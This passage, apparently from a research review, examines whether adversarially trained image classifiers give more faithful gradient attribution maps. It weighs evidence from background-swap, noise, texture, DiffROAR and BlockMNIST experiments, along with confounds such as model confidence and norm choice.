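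The usual tests of how steady attribution maps are also fail to separate the effect of the attribution method from that of the model. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made a network misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. When the output changes that much, a change in the map may accurately reflect a fragile classifier. The paper therefore proposes comparing the map of $x$ only with the maps of nearby images $\tilde x$ for which the score of the predicted class is almost the same, $|f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde x)| \leq \delta$. The older tests favor robust models because their outputs hardly change.

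Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, measured steadiness and location separately. Their method marks the top $K$% of a map's pixels as important, repeats this for 100 noisy copies of the image, and certifies a pixel if it gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. A certified pixel keeps its mark for every change to the image with an l2 length below

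$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With their settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10, a thirtieth of the l2 perturbation limit usually used for adversarial training on ImageNet. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Pixels whose mark changes too often get no certificate.

The study tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, none described as adversarially trained. It measured the maps' steadiness by the share of pixels that were certified. To measure location, it used two-by-two grids of photographs and calculated the share of pixels certified as important that fell in the correct photograph, where chance would give 25%. It computed the maps both at the input and at the network's last spatial layer.

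The plain gradient shows the conflict between the two measures most clearly. At the input of a ResNet-18, almost none of its pixels were certified, but the few certified as important lay in the right photograph more often than those of the other backpropagation-based methods. At the last layer, the gradient's map was among the most stable, but it located the right photograph no better than chance. The map there was an almost constant grid pattern that barely depended on the image, so noise hardly changed it.

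RISE did well on both steadiness and location, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels by passing it back through the layers under fixed rules. The last-layer gradient scored poorly on location but still did well in a deletion test. Anani and colleagues suggest this is because removing pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the classifier whether or not those pixels matter. So neither a robust model's steadier maps nor a good deletion score is evidence of better location. The experiment does not show how adversarially trained models would score, but the same grids would suit a comparison between a robust and a standard ResNet-50.

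### Norm, budget, architecture and random seed

A gain that appeared under only one norm should be attributed to that norm rather than to robustness in general. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s trained at l2 of 3 and l-infinity of 4/255 are about equally accurate, so comparing them on the same photographs would test this. One could also match models by how far their images lie from the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues' attacks gave an average l2 distance of 0.55 for the standard model, 2.62 for the l2 model, 2.06 for l-infinity at 4/255 and 1.95 for l-infinity at 8/255, so doubling the l-infinity budget did not increase the distance. The figure for the l2 model is less certain because the attacks succeeded on only 74% of its images, compared with 99% for the other two robust models.

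The gain may also peak at a particular perturbation budget, as Aggarwal and colleagues' results with bird classifiers suggest. A comparison at one budget can therefore miss or overstate the gain. Scoring models at several budgets would address this, and Salman and colleagues' collection makes that possible.

Architecture matters at least as much as any other factor that these studies varied. If the five architectures were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the gradient's average gain of 11.7 points in the pointing game would run from about 1 to 22 points. The error from sampling 2,000 photographs is less than 3 points either way for the ResNet-50, so testing more networks would improve precision much more than adding photographs.

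Nourelahi and colleagues' significance test looks stronger than this because it counts more observations. Their reported p < 0.003 for gradient-based maps is consistent with a rank test on 15 standard and 15 robust scores, from three methods on five networks of each type. Three scores from the same network are not independent, so the test overstates the evidence, although its result is in the same direction as the wider interval.

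A higher overlap score could also be due to the random seed. Two training runs that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the images can give different gradients, and Nourelahi and colleagues compare one standard network with one robust network per architecture. A gain of 20 points is unlikely to be due to the seed, but a gain of 3 or 4 points might be. Training several copies of each model with different seeds would settle this, and using smaller datasets would reduce the compute needed.

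| Explanation | Prediction | Control | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard gradient is noisier | Averaging out the noise closes the gap | SmoothGrad on both models, at several noise levels | For l2 of 3, SmoothGrad halves the gap in energy and leaves the gap in concentration almost unchanged (Wang and colleagues) |
| The robust map has steeper contrast | The gap disappears when both maps have the same spread of values | Equal selected area, or matched values | No matched comparison, but the pointing game ignores contrast and still shows a gain (Nourelahi and colleagues) |
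| The robust map traces edges | An edge detector scores about as well | Edge map on the same photographs; grids of several classes | Neither Nourelahi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report one |
| The robust map favours the centre | The robust map also gains against boxes from other photographs | Centred blob and shuffled boxes | Choe and colleagues' blob scores 52.5% on ImageNet; no score on the photographs used to compare the models |
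| The selected images favour the robust model | The gain disappears on random photographs | Score both sets | The average gain falls by a fifth to a third but stays positive (Nourelahi and colleagues) |
| The robust model is less accurate and less confident | The gain disappears when accuracy and confidence match | AdvProp networks | About half to nine tenths of the gain in localisation accuracy remains (Nourelahi and colleagues) |
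| Any smoothing has this effect | Noise-trained or gradient-aligned models gain as much | Score them against the same boxes | Recognisable gradients without adversarial training, judged by eye (Kaur and colleagues; Ganz and colleagues); no box scores |
| The norm or budget drives the gain | The gain differs between l2 and l-infinity, or peaks at one budget | Both norms and several budgets on the same photographs | No box comparison across norms; the smallest budget did best on birds (Aggarwal and colleagues) |
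| The architecture or seed drives the gain | The gain varies between networks | More architectures and repeated training runs | From 3 to 22 points across five architectures, with one pair of networks each (Nourelahi and colleagues) |

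## Whether robust models rely more on the object

Even if the gradient maps of robust models match the marked objects better after every control, the classifiers might still depend on the background. To find out what a classifier uses, researchers alter the photograph and see whether the classifier's prediction changes, or build images in which they know where the evidence is. Experiments that alter the background mostly find that l2-trained models depend on it more than standard models do, while the results for l-infinity training are mixed.

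### Objects on other backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested both norms on the same images, which none of the bounding-box comparisons does. They took twenty robust classifiers from Salman and colleagues' collection, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. Each set of ten has one model for each of five l2 budgets (0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5) and five l-infinity budgets (0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). They compared these with a standard model of each architecture.

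Their test images came from ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and cuts the objects out so that they can go onto new backgrounds. In the version called Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a dog may move from one lawn to another. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of any class, and the dog may end up at sea. Both versions contain pasted objects, so artefacts of the pasting should largely cancel out in the difference, which they call the background gap:

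$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell land birds from water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. They kept each network's weights fixed, trained only a new final layer, and measured how much accuracy dropped when the background didn't match the bird. The drop shows how easily a classifier that uses the network's existing features comes to rely on the background.

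| Test | l2 models with a larger gap than the standard model | l-infinity models with a larger gap than the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Gaps tended to grow with the budget. Five or six out of ten is about what one would expect if l-infinity training had no consistent effect on the gap. The counts are also not fully independent, because the twenty robust models share two standard models as baselines, so one unusual standard model would affect ten comparisons.

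Lower accuracy complicates the comparison. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi point out that a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose, so they also divide the gap by the accuracy on Mixed-Same. The ResNet-50 trained at an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy, and the standard one lost 9.7%. But low accuracy can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a random background halves the odds of a correct answer for every model. A model with 95% accuracy then falls to 90.5%, and one with 80% accuracy falls to 66.7%. The second model loses far more, in absolute and relative terms, although the background has the same effect on both models' odds.

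The l-infinity models partly control for this problem. At each step of the budget scale, the l2 and l-infinity models have similar accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, but larger gaps are much more common among the l2 models. Low accuracy alone therefore cannot explain the l2 result.

The l2 result also holds for other convolutional networks. A wide ResNet-50 trained at an l2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its standard counterpart's, and five further architectures trained at an l2 budget of 3 also had larger gaps than their standard counterparts. Some of the wide ResNets with l-infinity training had smaller gaps than the standard model, so adversarial training seems to have reduced their reliance on the background.

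### Photographs without the usual surroundings

Pasted images look unnatural, so evidence from ordinary photographs is useful. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared the accuracy of robust and standard models on two collections. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole ImageNet photographs. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in people's homes, often at odd angles and in odd places. Relative to their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, robust and standard models did roughly equally well on ImageNet-C, but robust models did worse on ObjectNet.

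They conclude that robust models do worse only where a shift breaks the usual link between object and surroundings. ObjectNet doesn't test this cleanly, because rotating a chair or photographing it from above changes how the chair itself looks, so a model that relied heavily on the usual outline of a chair would also fail. ImageNet-C may also overstate how well robust models handle shifts, since their training prepares them for small changes to pixel values.

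Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, instead sorted ImageNet's own photographs by how strongly they contain cues that accompany a class without belonging to it, such as water for otters. People inspected the internal features of a robust network and labelled some of them as spurious for a given class. An image's spuriosity is the average response of those features, standardised within the class:

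$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i \in S_c} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $S_c$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the response of feature $i$ to the image, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. For each of 357 classes, they compared accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest.

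All 89 models tested were less accurate when the cues were absent, by 10 to 30 points. Models that did well with the cues generally also did well without them, but adversarially trained models fell below this trend. For example, they did worse on otters on land than their accuracy on otters in water would predict. However, the ranking comes from an l2-trained ResNet-50, so it may favour the cues that robust networks respond to and therefore overstate how much those networks depend on the cues.

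The gap between the two sets of images depended more on the class than on the model. Its variance was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models, and the class-by-class gaps of two models had an average correlation of 0.69. Most of a classifier's dependence on surroundings therefore seems to come from the training photographs, where otters, for example, are usually in water. Adversarial training changes how the network learns from these photographs but does not remove the association between objects and surroundings in them.

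### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, corrupted one region of each photograph and left the other intact. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a dataset they call RIVAL10, and added random noise either inside the outline or outside it. If noise on the background reduces accuracy less than noise on the object does, the model depends more on the object. Write $a_{\text{bg}}$ for the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ for the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ for their average. Relative foreground sensitivity is

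$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for a model with that average accuracy, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. Accuracies of 80% and 60% give an RFS of 0.33, while 60% and 40% give 0.20, because the largest possible difference is 60 points when the average is 70% and 100 points when it is 50%.

The study tested each of about 5,000 test images at seven noise levels, with ten random draws per level. All the networks kept their original weights except for a new final layer for the ten classes. With this layer, the standard ResNet-50 classified 99.1% of clean images correctly and the ResNet-50 trained at an l2 budget of 3 classified 93.8% correctly, a much smaller difference than on the full ImageNet task.

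Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups, well below that of standard ResNets. Networks trained at l2 budgets of 1 and 3 scored about the same. The result held when Moayeri, Pope and colleagues gave the noise on both regions the same Euclidean length, so differences in size between backgrounds and objects do not explain it. When they painted the backgrounds grey instead, robust ResNets were among the models that lost the most accuracy.

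Even the weakest noise, when it covers half of a 224 by 224 colour image, has a Euclidean length of about 32, ten times the largest change these networks were trained to withstand. Accuracy could also drop either because background noise removes evidence the network used or because it adds patterns that interfere with its prediction. Grey paint adds fewer patterns but leaves an artificial edge around the object. The agreement among the noise, grey paint and swapped background tests is more convincing than any one of them alone.

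Moayeri, Pope and colleagues also measured how well GradCAM maps overlapped the object outlines. The average overlap was similar for models with very different RFS. Robust ResNets scored high on some of the overlap measures, even though they depended least on the object relative to the background. So a GradCAM map can match the object well even when the model is unusually sensitive to the background. However, adversarial training hardly changes GradCAM maps, and the researchers did not make the same comparison for input gradients.

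The later study by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi extended the noise test to l-infinity training and found that RFS fell for these models too. But on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core region of each image, the equivalent score fell only with l2 training, not with l-infinity training. This second test is closer to the task the networks were trained on because it uses all thousand classes.

All the robust networks in the noise and background-swap experiments are convolutional. In the same noise tests, the RFS of vision transformers rose as the noise became stronger, whereas that of ResNets stayed about the same. Only the transformers' features still supported accurate classification when Moayeri, Pope and colleagues trained a new final layer on photographs with grey backgrounds. Adversarial training may therefore not have the same effect on a transformer as on a ResNet.

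### Why adversarial training could favour the background

It may seem odd that training against attacks would make a model depend more on the background. The theory that Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi offer uses linear regression, with the output $Y = \langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W$, where $X$ is the input and $W$ is random noise. Some inputs are core features, which determine $Y$. The others are spurious: they correlate with the core features but have zero weight in $\theta^{\text{opt}}$. For normally distributed data, they prove that the expected squared error under the worst attack with budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm is

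$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2 = 1-c_1^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack, and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the attack norm, so $q=1$ for l-infinity attacks and $q=2$ for l2 attacks. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the best weights are $\theta^{\text{opt}}$, which are zero on the spurious features. When $\varepsilon > 0$, weights with a slightly larger $\sigma_\theta^2$ can lower the loss under attack if they have a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$.

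A simple case shows how the norm determines whether spurious features help. Suppose one core feature equals $Y$, and three spurious features also happen to equal $Y$ in the training data. All the weightings in the table predict $Y$ perfectly on clean data. In the last row, one of the spurious features is scaled up to equal $3Y$.

| Weights | Largest change in the output, l2 attack | Largest change in the output, l-infinity attack |
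|---|---|---|
| 1 on the core feature | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1/4 on each of the four features | $0.5\,\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1/3 on the enlarged spurious feature | $0.33\,\varepsilon$ | $0.33\,\varepsilon$ |

An l2 attacker has one budget for the whole input, so spreading the weight over more features halves the damage. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so spreading the weight does not reduce the damage. A spurious feature helps against an l-infinity attack only if it has a larger scale than the core features. In the earlier linear example, l-infinity training also favoured strong signals, whether they came from the bird or the water.

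Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under l1 and l2 attacks, the share of the squared weights on spurious features grew with the attack budget. Under l-infinity attacks, the model used the spurious features only after the researchers scaled them up. When the researchers changed the correlation between core and spurious features, models that used both kinds of features did worse than models restricted to the core features.

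The scale of a background cue in a photograph would be how much the pixel values must change before the background fits another class. Turning a lake into a meadow takes a large change, but a small one may be enough to turn one kind of woodland into another. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that this difference in scale explains why l-infinity training lowered foreground sensitivity with ten broad classes but not with a thousand fine-grained ones. This is plausible, but they did not measure the scale of any background cue.

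They also tested whether a spurious cue can make a classifier more robust to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained ordinary ResNet-18s on them. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. On ImageNet-9, networks trained and tested with matching backgrounds also gained more accuracy under attack than on clean images in nearly all cases. Training a network to withstand attacks could therefore encourage it to use the background.

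The theory is limited because it assumes unlimited data and a complete separation between core and spurious features. That separation suits backgrounds better than, say, an object's colour. In the theory, a standard model does not rely on spurious features at all, so adversarial training can only increase that reliance. The theory therefore cannot explain the wide ResNets whose background gap shrank after l-infinity training.

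### Shape and texture

Robust models also use different features of the object than standard models do. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained ResNet-18s on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and Caltech-256 (257 categories). They used style transfer to give the test images the textures of other pictures while keeping the overall shapes. A classifier that recognises a cat by its fur should fail on such an image, but one that recognises the outline should do better.

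Lower accuracy could affect this comparison too, so Zhang and Zhu included an "underfit" control, a network that they trained on clean images and stopped training when it was about as accurate as the robust ones. The table gives each network's accuracy on repainted images whose originals it classified correctly.

| Training | Repainted Caltech-256 | Repainted Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 7.3% |
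| Underfit standard | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| l-infinity, budget 1 | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| l-infinity, budget 4 | 21.1% | 20.5% |
| l-infinity, budget 8 | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| l2, budget 4 | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| l2, budget 12 | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| Single-step attack, budget 8 | 21.2% | 15.1% |

The l-infinity budgets are presumably in units of 1/255. The l2 budgets cannot be on the usual scale from 0 to 1, because the network trained to withstand a change of length 12 reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would hardly be possible on that scale.

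Robust models recognised more repainted images under both norms, and the underfit control rules out lower accuracy as the reason. But all the models failed on more than three quarters of the repainted images, and on Caltech-256 the robust models' advantage was only about 3 to 6 points. Zhang and Zhu found the same tendency when they pushed every pixel value towards black or white, which removes texture but keeps contours. The robust models lost less accuracy as the distortion increased.

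The preference for shape does not seem to require much robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained with a single-step attack at budget 8 classified only 0.01% of PGD-attacked images correctly, but it recognised twice as many repainted images as the standard network. Smaller budgets did about as well as larger ones. Similarly, the maps from Aggarwal and colleagues' bird classifiers were best at the smallest budget.

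A preference for shape can explain why robust models' gradients look like drawings of the object. But it is weak evidence that these models rely less on the background, because backgrounds also contain shapes, such as shorelines and fence posts. A classifier may use a duck's outline more than the texture of its feathers and still use the edge of the pond. The results on texture and on backgrounds therefore do not contradict each other.

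### Why Insertion and Deletion cannot compare the models

If robust models do not rely more on the object, their gradients may instead reflect more accurately what the models use. Insertion and Deletion, which add or remove pixels in order of attribution, seem to be an easy way to test this. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, adversarial training lowered GradCAM's Insertion score on the ResNet-50 from 0.80 to 0.47 (worse) and its Deletion score from 0.115 to 0.056 (better). GradCAM's pointing score did not change.

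As with the RISE scores, the contradiction comes largely from the robust model's lower confidence. Suppose a model gives the class a probability $c$ on the full image and $c\,r(t)$ when a fraction $t$ of the pixels is visible, so that $r(1) = 1$. Then

$$\text{Insertion} = c\int_0^1 r_{\text{ins}}(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{Deletion} = c\int_0^1 r_{\text{del}}(t)\,dt ,$$

where the two curves differ in which pixels are visible. Halving $c$ halves both scores, even if the map and the shapes of the curves stay the same. One score then suggests that the map has become worse and the other that it has become better.

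Dividing each model's scores by its average confidence (0.89 and 0.56) gives Insertion scores of 0.90 and 0.84, and Deletion scores of 0.13 and 0.10. The two tests still give conflicting results, but the drop shrinks from 41% to 7% for Insertion and from 51% to 23% for Deletion. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the two networks may also react differently to half-erased pictures, which neither saw in training.

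### Retraining on the selected pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoid both problems by training new networks on the partly erased images. Their method, DiffROAR, starts with a trained model and ranks the pixels of every training and test image by the size of its input gradient. It then makes two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom $k$%. A new network of the same architecture trains on each copy, and the score is the difference in test accuracy:

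$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

A random ranking scores about zero. A positive score means the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than those with small gradients. The original model's confidence doesn't affect the score, because the new networks make the predictions, and they have been trained on partly erased images.

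For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, meaning the pixels the gradient ranked highest were less useful for classification than the ones it ranked lowest. For robust ResNets, the score was positive under both l2 and l-infinity training, and it rose with the budget. Three other convolutional architectures gave similar results. With 20% of the pixels kept, their standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and the versions trained at an l-infinity budget of 6/255 scored about 15.

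This is the clearest evidence in favour of l-infinity gradients on photographs, but it concerns information about the class, which may lie outside the object. If water helps to identify ducks, keeping the water raises the score. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. The method can also fail when many pixels carry the same information, because removing some of them then loses no information.

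The pattern of erased pixels might also reveal the class. A robust gradient tends to follow contours, so the remaining pixels can trace the outline of a frog, and a new network could recognise the frog from their arrangement alone. Replacing the erased pixels with random noise instead of zeros did not change the results, but the arrangement would still be at least partly visible in the noise. Some of the robust models' advantage may therefore come from their gradients resembling drawings.

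### A dataset with a planted answer

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network uses to classify a photograph, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

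Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the uninformative pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so both kinds of network relied on the digit. However, the gradient was large on both the digit and the pattern in the standard networks, but only on the digit in robust networks trained at l2 budgets of 2 and 4.

Adversarial training improved the maps without changing which block determined the answer. Measured against a box around the digit, the robust networks' maps would have scored much higher, even though these networks did not rely on the digit more.

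Shah and colleagues attribute the standard networks' poor maps to "feature leakage", in which the gradient highlights places where the digit can appear in other images, as well as where it is in the current one. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and not the pattern.

They also prove a version of this for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input has $d$ blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. They show that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient of equal size on all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the others. The gradient therefore marks every block where the signal can occur, but doesn't show which one contains it in a given input.

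A small example shows why an attack would discourage such leakage. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are zero. A network that adds up the first five numbers classifies every clean example correctly, and its gradient is the same on all five. An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.35 can move each of the five against the correct class, which changes a score of 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$ and flips the answer.

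A second network could set to zero any number smaller than 0.35 in absolute value and shrink the others by 0.35. Under the same attack, the four empty places contribute nothing and the signal contributes $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$, so the answer stays correct. This network's gradient is zero at the empty places. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with this dataset, the gradient of a network trained at an l-infinity budget of 0.35 also marked only the place with the signal.

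The standard gradient reflects the fact that a digit drawn into the other block could change the network's answer. But someone who reads the map as an explanation of this particular answer would wrongly think that the pattern of lines mattered. As in BlockMNIST, the position of the object varies in photographs, so leakage may well explain part of the noise in standard gradients. It does not obviously explain why the highest-ranked pixels of standard ResNets carried less information than the lowest-ranked ones.

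### How overlap can rise while reliance on the object falls

The results on backgrounds and on gradients seem to conflict. If robust gradients describe the classifier more accurately, and l2-trained classifiers depend more on the background, their attribution maps should show more background. But Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found that a model trained at an l2 budget of 3 had more of its attribution inside the box than a standard model did.

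Both can be true if the standard map is mostly noise. If the box covers half the picture, the earlier formula for a noisy map gives an energy score of $qp + 0.5(1-q)$.

| | Share of attribution that is signal, $q$ | Share of signal on the object, $p$ | Energy in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Robust model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

In this example, the robust model relies less on the object, with 70% of its signal there instead of 80%, but its map scores higher. The values of $q$ and $p$ for real networks are unknown, and for l-infinity models the background tests disagree on whether $p$ falls. The example shows only that the overlap score can rise when the model relies less on the object, and BlockMNIST shows that it can also rise when reliance doesn't change.

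A researcher could test this more directly with ImageNet-9 and the released ResNets by measuring how much of the gradient lies on the background of each photograph and then replacing the background. If robust gradients describe the classifier well, its predictions should change most often for the photographs with the most attribution on the background, and this relation should be weaker for standard models. Running the test on l2 and l-infinity models of similar accuracy would also show whether the two kinds of training differ in what the classifier uses or only in how clearly the gradient shows it.
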